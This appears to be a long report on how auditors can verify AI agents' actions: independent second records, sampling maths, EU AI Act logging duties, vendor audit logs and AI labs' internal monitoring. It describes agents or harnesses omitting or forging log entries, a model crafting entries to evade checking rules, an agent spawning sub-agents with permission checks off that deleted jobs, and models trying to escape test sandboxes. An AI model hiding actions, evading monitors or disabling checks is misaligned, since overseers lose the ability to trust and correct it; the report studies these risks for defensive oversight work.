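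State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. Its log shows that somebody using Alvarez's account clicked to confirm the email in the agent's chat window, but it records no grant. The gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete for the period in which anybody could have approved a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. The email therefore violated P-7, and this one violation disproves the claim for the whole month.

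In State D, the agent's log for tx-31 records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Alvarez may have approved a grant that no longer appears anywhere, so the verdict for this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

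In State E, the agent's log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent signed and hash-chained the log, and every entry verifies. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only to emails the agent sent. The verdict on P-7 therefore stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, identifies the sender.

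One lost file can affect more than one verdict. If the hour missing in State D had come before the agent sent tx-23, Alvarez could have approved a grant for tx-23 during that hour. The auditor would then have to withdraw the finding of a violation in State C.

### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone can never support some claims. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, a and b, both with valid grants. If it had also sent a third email, c, without a grant and left it out of the log, the log would be the same.

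The log is identical in both versions, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. But the claim is false in the version with c and true in the version without it, so "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one version. A method that never returns a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

Hash chains and signatures do not help the auditor tell the two versions apart. In both, the agent chains and signs entries for a and b only, so the fingerprints are identical, and giving the latest one to an outsider does not help. The gateway's log differs between the versions because it contains c in only one. If the server's grant log is also complete and has no grant for c, the auditor can report a violation.

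Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. If a company's sales material makes a promise about "every" email, an auditor can contradict it with one well-documented exception. Supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any exception, which the company's own logs can never provide.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. It also assumes that the gateway and the server are accurate and beyond their control. The first assumption is questionable, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness add a false entry. But relying on it does little harm in State C, where the entry counts against the firm that supplied it.

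The bigger limitation is that the proof concerns certainty, which auditors rarely have. An auditor who has tested a harness on 100 staged runs and found no missing entries has good reason to think its March log is probably complete, but that confidence comes from the tests, not the log. Zhao constructed the email case to teach the method and did not test whether auditors who use it reach better verdicts.

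### Why a click is weaker than a grant

Under P-7, clicking to confirm the email does not count as approving it, so the firm could object to the verdict in State C. Alvarez, or at least somebody using Alvarez's account, did click, and in ordinary English that sounds like a person approving the email. Under the draft internet standard on which Zhao models the firm's system, such confirmations similarly "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

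What an auditor can prove depends partly on who keeps the record. The chat window is part of the agent's software, so a fault or a manipulated agent could log a click that nobody made. The authorisation server keeps a separate log that the agent cannot edit.

A grant also records exactly what the person approved. Suppose Alvarez clicks "yes" when the agent offers to email a summary to the outside lawyer, and the agent then attaches the whole case file. A log entry that reads "user confirmed" would look the same for either attachment. If the grant contains the summary's hash, the auditor can see that it doesn't cover the case file. The firm could also have the gateway check for a matching grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped tx-23.

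Neither record shows what Alvarez understood. The server's log for tx-19 shows an approval at 10:02:11, but not whether Alvarez had opened the attachment. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command planted among their permission requests. A separate server would have recorded those approvals accurately, but they would still have been bad decisions. How people respond to planted test cases is better evidence of attention than any approval log. Zhao recommends asking people to approve a well-defined batch through the server instead of confirming every email in the chat window, because constant requests may lead people to approve automatically.

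### Drawing a sample of decisions

An auditor can rarely examine every decision in detail, and usually checks a random sample. If a share p of decisions broke the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

| Decisions checked, no violations found | Highest plausible violation rate (95% confidence) |
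|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the auditor checks 300 random refunds and finds no violations, the true rate is probably below about 1%. In a shop that pays 100,000 refunds a year, that still leaves room for almost 1,000 improper ones. A sample cannot establish that every refund followed the rules, although a single violation in it would disprove that claim.

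The calculation is valid only if the auditor samples from a complete list. Suppose the shop's log contains 10,000 refunds, all of them proper, and the agent has paid another 200 without approval or a log entry. The real violation rate is about 2%, but an auditor could check all 10,000 logged refunds and find no violations. If the auditor instead samples 300 payments from the payment company's list of 10,200, the chance of including at least one of the unlogged refunds is more than 99%.

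Financial auditors have long known that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors (the PCAOB), warns of this problem. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, it suggests sampling shipping documents instead of the sales ledger.

Missing documents weaken the result too. Under the same standard, the auditor considers how the result would change if every item they could not examine were wrong. Suppose the approval records for 3 of the 300 refunds are lost. If all three refunds were violations, the highest plausible rate would rise from 1.0% to about 2.6%. If the shop can tolerate 3%, the auditor can stop there. Otherwise, they have to look for other evidence. The auditor should also ask why the records are missing.

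The reviewer's own mistakes have a similar effect, and a larger sample does not remove them. If a reviewer recognises half of the violations they examine and finds none in 300 refunds, they can conclude only that the violation rate is probably below 2%.

Random audits may also discourage violations. But in the economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), no audit rate or penalty deters every type of agent if an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation.

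### Cost, private data and a second record that is wrong

A second writer can require little code and add little delay. The ledger in Dai and colleagues' experiment needed about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each harness's record format, and delayed each call to the model by about a millisecond. It took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, though the researchers calculate that 1.1 times would have been enough without repeated copies. These figures leave out the work of investigating mismatches and updating the rules whenever a harness changes its format, which will probably cost more than the storage. Often a second record already exists. The shop can download its payment company's statement, and most firms run a mail gateway. The main expense for these businesses is comparing the records regularly.

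Privacy is a more serious objection. A ledger that copies every message between harness and model also copies every customer complaint and medical detail in those messages, and gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. To check P-7, the gateway needs the time, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the sending program, but not the text of the email. The drawback is that the firm can't later use this record to answer a question nobody anticipated, such as whether an email revealed a client's name. That is acceptable for most refunds and emails. Where a mistake could kill someone, the firm can keep fuller records and protect them with encryption and separate keys.

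The second record may also be wrong. When two records disagree, the auditor knows there is a problem but not which record to believe. Some disagreements are harmless. One harness in the benchmark shortened long files in its own record, so the record differed from the ledger although nobody had tampered with either. Other errors are harder to see because both records contain them. In one experiment, the researchers set up a harness to change a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's record. The false result then entered the ledger through the messages to the model. The other half of the ledger, which recorded how each program had ended, revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. A second writer is therefore more reliable when it records what happened as well as what the harness reported.

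An agent or its harness might also bypass the second writer. Dai and colleagues prevented this in the GPT-5.5 runs by giving each harness a network connection that led only to the recording software. A company would need a similar restriction, because a mail gateway cannot record a document that an agent shares through a web link. The researchers also gave an AI model the checking rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 35 entries that reused a genuine sentence from the same record passed, while none of the 65 with new wording did. A small change to the rules stopped the reuse but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness. An organisation should expect to keep repairing its rules as people or agents learn to get around them.

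Records can be independent of the agent without being independent of the company. In the email case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. This separation protects well against a faulty agent or the team that runs it, but much less against senior managers, who can give orders to all three teams. PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside a company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it alone.

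An auditor may be able to check the ledger against copies held by the model's host. The company that hosted GPT-5.5 had stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the host returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. If an auditor receives such copies through the firm under review, the firm could have edited them. Guidance from PCAOB (2025) restates a rule that auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside information they receive through the company they are auditing. It is simpler to request the copies directly from the host before it deletes them.

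## What do laws and standards require to be recorded, and for whom?

A company that keeps a second record of its agent's actions usually does so by choice. Laws and standards require less, and their requirements differ by role. Operators need ways to step in, supervisors need to know how the system performs, and auditors need logs that are kept until the audit. The EU AI Act addresses all of these needs, but its main duties have not taken effect yet.

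### When the EU duties start

Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. If one of these laws requires an outside assessment of a product, an AI system is generally high-risk if it is that product or helps to keep it safe.

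The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. None of the amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 or 26, the main articles on logs and oversight.

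Each organisation has to decide for itself whether a system is high-risk, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. The examples used so far would probably fall out like this:

| System | Probable status | Logging and oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that scores job interviews | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that reads head scans | High-risk under Annex I, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
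| Agent that pays refunds | Not high-risk | Never |
| Agent that trades shares | Not high-risk | Never under the Act, but financial rules apply |

The scan tool is the least certain case. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, so the earlier date might apply if moving scans up the queue counts as triage. The Commission can limit several duties, including logging, for products already covered by laws that give equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

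Older systems may be exempt altogether. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a scan tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, a private hospital that buys another copy in 2029 could use it without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the municipality's interview tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Operators: the power to intervene

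Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
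- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A rota that allowed 15 seconds to review each scan would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Keeping a log is a separate duty from these requirements. A hospital could meet them with a good screen and well-trained radiologists, yet have no record that would show an auditor what any of them did.

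### Supervisors: instructions and a duty to monitor

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect it, and the oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A safety officer could learn from the instructions that the scan tool is less reliable on scans taken after brain surgery.

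Article 26 requires the hospital to use those instructions to monitor the tool. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. In the earlier example, the clinical lead who suspended the tool after 20 missed bleeds would probably have been carrying out a legal duty.

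The article doesn't specify what to count. A hospital could track only the overall error rate, which barely moved in that example, and believe it was complying. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans, and hospitals may be able to use parts of both.

The Act lets deployers organise oversight as they see fit, so it doesn't separate the operator's job from the supervisor's. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, does call on organisations to define and differentiate the roles of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them, but it doesn't list the records each role needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that the framework spreads audit capability across all four of its functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

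### Auditors: logs and access

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. It lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system. All three mainly serve supervisors. The article does not list checking a single disputed decision, though it calls for a level of "traceability" that suits the system's purpose.

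Under *Article 19* (activeMind.legal), providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 gives deployers the same minimum and the same limits.

Six months is short for an auditor. The family in the earlier example asked in September about a scan from March. If the exact dates were 20 September and 10 March, a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the entry ten days before the family asked. It would then have to argue that six months was appropriate for a tool that looks for brain bleeds, and laws on medical records may well require longer. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator who arrived in the third year could find the documentation but not the logs.

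The market surveillance authority is the Act's nearest equivalent to an outside auditor. Article 74 entitles it to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. It can demand the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the system conforms. Article 21 lets authorities request the logs that the provider controls.

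The 2026 amendment gave more detailed powers to the AI Office, the Commission's own enforcement body. The Office supervises a narrower set of systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that belong to the largest online platforms. It can enter premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors and order a company to retain any data the Office needs. The retention power resembles the preservation order in the New York Times case. The Office has five years to impose a fine, but a retention order would help its investigation only if the Office issued it before the logs expired.

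National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain machine-readable information through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could use this to examine interview scores for applicants whose first language isn't English. A company's internal auditor has none of these powers, and their access depends on the company's own rules and its contract with the vendor.

The words "under their control" matter more when agents are involved. If an interview agent runs on one company's software and another company's model, the model's host may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the whole system, so neither retention duty would bind it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that no single log captures all of a decision shared by several agents. But Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and access that suppliers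 must give the provider, and a careful provider would include logs in it.

### The affected person: an explanation

People affected by a decision have no right to the log under these articles, but the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles some of them to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision rests on the output of an Annex III system and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

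A rejected job applicant could use this right. Article 86 doesn't cover Annex I products, so the family in the head-scan case probably couldn't use it unless the tool also counts as emergency triage.

The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that data protection law takes precedence. The right under that law mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 should matter most when a person decides with an AI system's help.

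*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. A deployer can explain a decision properly only if it kept the relevant records. The municipality recorded no reasons at its shortlisting meeting, so its staff would have had to explain a rejection from memory.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which took effect on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the Act largely exempts systems sold before then if they remain unchanged. Probably few people can use the right yet.

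### The one use with a list of fields

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The system must be able to log at least:

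- when each use started and ended
- the database it searched
- the input that produced a match
- who verified the result

Here the Act requires both oversight and a record of it, which it rarely does. An auditor could see from the log whether two people had taken part.

Even this list omits the time of each verification. If a stadium turned a visitor away after the system reported a match, an auditor could not tell whether the two people had verified the match first. The refund records had the same problem when they lacked an approval time.

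Article 26 adds requirements for police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a suspect from objective facts. They must also document each use of the system in the police file. Someone outside the police writes the approval, so an auditor has a second record to compare with the system's log.

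### Standards that could fill in the details

Two technical standards on logging were close to completion in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, the international one, had been in its final approval stage since 28 August, and the European prEN 18229-1 was also awaiting approval, as Zhao reports. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the capabilities AI systems need to log events and how the logged information is structured. The European standard could carry more legal weight, because once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers.

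For AI agents, there is also the question of whose authority they act under. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes how to identify and authorise agents. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. According to Zhao, these include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A record could therefore show that an agent asked to send an email but not to which address, so an auditor could not tell whether the approval covered that address. The draft also leaves each organisation to write its own policies and compliance criteria.

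The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a security group, comes closer to what an auditor needs. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, it covers the approver's identity, a timestamp, the action's parameters and the outcome. For refund R-1047, that would mean recording Osei's name, the £340 and the completed payment. But the standard includes only one timestamp, and the auditor needs two, one for the approval and one for the payment. The standard is voluntary, so a company could add the second.

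A July 2026 NIST draft on public documentation provides templates for data sets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A company using them would have no set place to describe the approval step that determines whether an agent's action takes effect.

### What finance already requires

Financial firms have lived with detailed record-keeping rules for much longer. The EU's RTS 6, a 2017 regulation on trading algorithms, assigns tasks to roles that closely match those in the oversight chain:

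| Role | Task under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Trader in charge of the algorithm | Monitor its trading in real time |
| Risk management | Monitor as well, with alerts within five seconds, and write a yearly validation report |
| Internal audit | Audit that report |

The firm must also record each material change to its trading software, including who made it and who approved it. High-frequency trading firms keep detailed records of their orders for five years. EU law also requires trading venues to keep order data, so an auditor can compare a firm's records with the venue's. The AI Act has no general equivalent to this requirement for a second set of records.

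In the US, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep order tickets for three years and their main ledgers for six. Since amendments in 2022, brokers can either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which they can recreate the original. A senior executive or an outside party must also undertake to give regulators access.

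These storage rules protect the integrity of saved records, but they don't ensure that every required record is saved. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms never saved. The recordkeeping rules were well established and allowed the SEC to punish the firms, but they had not prevented the omission.

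AI agents can also break three assumptions behind the financial rules. As Ren and colleagues point out, the rules depend on a firm having written down its decision logic, its books describing its whole position, and a tested version behaving the same way until somebody changes it. In the NVIDIA example, the order records would show what the agent bought and when, but not the false information in its memory that led to the purchase.

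In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's guidance SR 26-2 and a matching bulletin from another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, replaced the main US standard on model risk. Both exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank can still apply the same principles to its agents, but the guidance includes no instructions for doing so. In the EU, the markets regulator ESMA published a briefing that holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and extends ESMA's expectations on governance and explanation to AI.

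### Is a duty to log enough?

Complying with Article 12 and keeping logs for the required period may not give an auditor the necessary evidence. Zhao's main objection is that the article requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. The harness can write the whole log, and if it omits an event, the auditor may have to return an undecidable verdict. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly concludes that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible.

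*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI software, partly to debug its product and partly to comply with Article 12. The log let developers follow in detail what the AI had done, but it identified only the customer's organisation, not the person who had checked the result. The company listed this as a compliance gap, although the Act requires that person to be identified only for biometric identification. For most other systems, the same log might comply and still leave an auditor unable to find out who approved a decision.

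*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the Act already requires more than logs of inputs, outputs and errors for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anybody checked. The paper proposes logging handovers of authority, oversight checks, corrections and who owned the final decision. These records would be useful, but the legal argument is less convincing. Lawmakers expressly required the names of human verifiers for one use, which suggests they did not mean to require them for all.

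There are good reasons not to prescribe which fields a log must contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Act as prescribing outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, rather than the design that achieves them. A system that reads scans and one that scores interviews make different decisions, so a single list would include fields useless to one and omit fields the other needs. Financial regulators can prescribe a format because share orders resemble each other. Statutes are also slow to amend, while agents' software changes every few months. And requiring a second copy of everything would conflict with privacy, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs showed.

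*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) finds that each system's designer currently works out what to log from the legal text alone. With this flexibility, two vendors of interview tools could keep incompatible records and both believe that they comply. The organisation that chooses what to log is also the one whose conduct an auditor may later question. The standards should narrow these differences, but they are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties.

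Zhao suggests guidance under which each organisation would name a second source of records for every class of consequential action, such as a mail gateway for emails, and routinely compare the two records. The guidance would not need to set a fixed format. The shop in the refund example would write one line for its £200 rule, naming the approval log and the payment company's statement as the evidence, and a hospital would write something different. A provider of a high-risk system could put these lines in its technical documentation, which is kept for ten years and which authorities can already demand.

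## What do AI companies give supervisors and auditors today?

The law leaves most of the detail open, so an auditor's evidence often depends on what a vendor chose to build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell AI assistants and agents to businesses, and all offer audit logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published some details about how they monitor the agents their own staff use.

### Four business products compared

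The table below draws on Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* and Microsoft's documentation on its Copilot assistants and on Agent 365, its service for managing agents. A compliance API lets a customer's own software fetch records. The OpenAI entry on tool calls comes instead from Elastic, whose software collects logs, and the one on approvals comes from a post by OpenAI (2026) about its coding agent, Codex. "Not stated" means that these documents do not mention the item, though the product may still record it.

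| December 2026 (Microsoft's Copilot entries: February 2026) | Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Google: Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft: Copilot and Agent 365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the records | The primary owner issues a key; other owners can do so for their own organisation | The workspace owner, for messages; an owner or administrator, for some single types of log | An administrator turns logging on; readers need a log-viewing role | IT administrators see totals; data security administrators see all agent activity |
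| Prompts and responses | Yes, in transcripts | Yes | Only if the customer switches content logging on | Message identifiers only; a separate tool tries to fetch the text |
| Tool calls | Yes, with long ones cut short | Yes, for Codex and workspace agents | Some actions, if content logging is on | Files and other resources used; Agent 365 also records tool use |
| Human approvals | Not stated for transcripts | Yes, in Codex's telemetry; not stated for compliance logs | Not stated | Not stated |
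| Model used | Yes | Yes | Yes, except when a specialised agent takes over | Yes, with version |
| Retention | Six years by default for activity logs and for sessions on users' computers | 30 days | Not stated | 30 days for Agent 365; 180 days for other companies' AI apps |
| Export | Through the API | Log files, through the API | Routing to other Google Cloud storage | Search results as a CSV file |

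The table has no row for operators because they work in the product itself. When Codex asks for permission, for example, the programmer using it can approve just that action or every action of that type for the session.

Administrators, who come closest to supervisors, mostly get usage figures. OpenAI's *Governance* lists Codex dashboards that count daily users, tasks, code reviews and people's reactions to those reviews. Anthropic's analytics cover usage and cost, and Agent 365 shows usage trends, performance signals and agents' general health. None of these is an error rate. OpenAI deliberately leaves out the share of suggestions that programmers accept, because people usually accept a change first and deal with it afterwards, which puts the share at almost 100%. Leaving it out is sensible, since approval rates are so uninformative, but a supervisor who wants to know whether programmers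 catch Codex's mistakes still has to plant mistakes and check whether they are caught.

### Who lets the auditor in?

An auditor can see these records only if the customer's own administrators grant access. Anthropic separates permission to read content from permission to delete it, so an owner can issue a key that lets an auditor read transcripts but change nothing. The owner can also switch off the compliance API, and most activity that occurs while it is off is permanently lost. But the log records who switched it off and when, so an auditor can see the gap and ask about it.

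Google Cloud lets a customer restrict readers to part of a log or hide particular fields. A hospital could use this to show a safety officer times and agent names but not the text of prompts. Microsoft comes closest to offering separate views for supervisors and auditors, since IT administrators see aggregated activity while data security administrators can open the audit log. In all of these products, the customer decides whether the person who grants access is independent of the team that runs the agent, as the custodian in the earlier permissions table would be.

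People under review may also be able to remove evidence. When a user deletes a chat in Claude, the compliance API still returns the date of deletion but not the content. An auditor could see that an operator deleted a conversation the day after a complaint, but not what it contained.

### What the records leave out

Suppose the online shop built its refund agent directly on Claude, using an ordinary API key. Anthropic's compliance API would then show administrative events but no prompts or responses, so the auditor would depend on the shop's own logs and the payment company's statement.

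The auditor would get much more if the agent were Claude Code or Cowork, two of Anthropic's own agents, and staff ran it on their computers while signed in to a company account. According to its *Retrieve session transcripts*, Anthropic builds transcripts of these sessions on its own servers from the requests that reach the model, so an employee can't change them by editing a log file on a laptop. This makes Anthropic a kind of second writer, although a less independent one than a mail gateway, because it also makes the agent. The transcripts cover what the agent asked for and what came back. If the agent started a program that kept deleting files after reporting success, the transcript would not show those later deletions.

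The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning, the definitions of its tools and the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. An auditor could follow the agent's steps but couldn't replay a decision faithfully without getting those instructions from the team that wrote them. Gemini Enterprise has a similar gap. If a specialised agent does all the work on a request, the field that should name the model is empty.

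Some of the details these products do record would have helped in earlier examples. For each file that Copilot tries to open, Microsoft's log can show whether the attempt succeeded and, if not, which policy blocked it. A comparable entry for payments would have exposed the split refund. According to Elastic, OpenAI's logs record when a workspace agent reads or writes its memory. Such a record would have helped with the trading agent, which stored its false belief about NVIDIA in its own memory.

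For agents that a customer builds or buys elsewhere, Microsoft lets developers decide what to send to Agent 365. The team whose agent is under review would therefore also choose the evidence.

### Thirty days or six years

OpenAI's compliance logs and Agent 365 keep records for only 30 days, so an auditor who asked in December about refund R-1047, which went out on 14 October, would find nothing in either. Microsoft keeps a log of administrators' changes to Copilot agents for up to 180 days, or 365 with its E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). The EU requires customers with high-risk systems to keep records for at least six months, so they will have to copy some of these records elsewhere.

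OpenAI recommends that customers who want a longer history download the logs continuously. The customer's own staff then keep the long-term copy, and a small mistake in the copying program can leave gaps in it. Anthropic warns that a program that requests only sessions updated since the exact time of its last run can miss a session that Anthropic had not yet finished indexing. No later run will fetch that session, and no error message will appear. Anthropic advises customers to overlap the time windows and recheck older periods.

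### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the logs, measurements and traces that software sends out as it runs. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for details such as the model, the number of tokens, the agent and the tool it called. If two companies use these names, a supervisor could count failed tool calls across both companies' agents in a single query.

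The conventions do not make anyone fill in the fields, keep the records or protect them from changes. They also do not help when the harness never reported an action. Vendors often omit the most useful content by default, partly for privacy. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* explains that Claude Code's telemetry hides prompts and responses and omits tool inputs unless someone changes the settings. Anthropic says that Cowork exports nothing until an administrator configures it.

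A shared vocabulary can leave out approvals. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an event called "codex.tool_decision" that records the tool, whether its use was approved or denied, and whether that decision came from a user or from the configuration. An auditor needs that last detail to know whether a person approved something. But the event is specific to Codex, so an auditor who compares it with another vendor's agent has to work out which of that agent's events mean the same thing.

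Codex also has an Auto-review feature, in which a second AI agent approves low-risk requests, and some high-risk ones if the user has given enough authority. Vaughan mentions only users and configuration as sources of a decision, so it is unclear how the log would label an approval by an AI. If the log labelled it as a user's decision, an auditor would wrongly conclude that a human had approved the request.

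### Who reads the alerts inside the laboratories?

OpenAI's staff use its coding agent, Codex. When security software on an employee's computer reports something unusual, an AI triage agent analyzes the Codex logs, including the original request, tool calls and approvals. The security team uses this analysis to judge whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalation. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools staff use and how often the sandbox, the restricted environment around Codex, blocks or interrupts it. OpenAI's post gives no error rate for the triage agent and doesn't name anyone above the security team who sees these totals.

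Anthropic has published more. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, describes two Claude models that check internal traffic afterwards. One reads only the model's output, and the other reads the prompt too. How much they read depends on where the traffic comes from. The last two columns below give the chance that at least one of n requests is picked for checking, calculated as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ for a sampling rate s. The calculation assumes that the software picks each request independently.

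| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of 10 requests | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | All | 100% | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding harnesses | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
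| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

A further automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do, read these by hand. Fifty runs are few enough to read carefully, but the count is little guide to how many problems never reached the researchers. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in traffic sampled at a rate of 0.2%. An agent that made 100 requests in that traffic had less than a one in five chance of having any of them sampled.

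Some agents were not monitored at all. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic was not logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this, so the agent's intention is undecidable in Zhao's terms.

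In another case, a monitoring failure went unnoticed for almost a year. A setting meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters for contractors who were rating Anthropic's models. It also stopped the software from logging what the filters would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026. A reviewer who relied on alerts would have had no sign of the fault. A few planted test requests would probably have revealed it in the first week.

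Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier to the environments where it tests models. When a model tries to break out of one, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic's Risk Report turns results like these into ratings for people at higher levels of oversight. In August, for example, its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of the report, but it had not done so for this one, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

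### What have outside reviewers been allowed to read?

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). The documents included the unredacted report and a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that challenges the company's safety arguments. Anthropic asked both METR and this team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

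For the 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) again received the unredacted version and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. The full version contained five passages that the public one lacked, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR judged how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.

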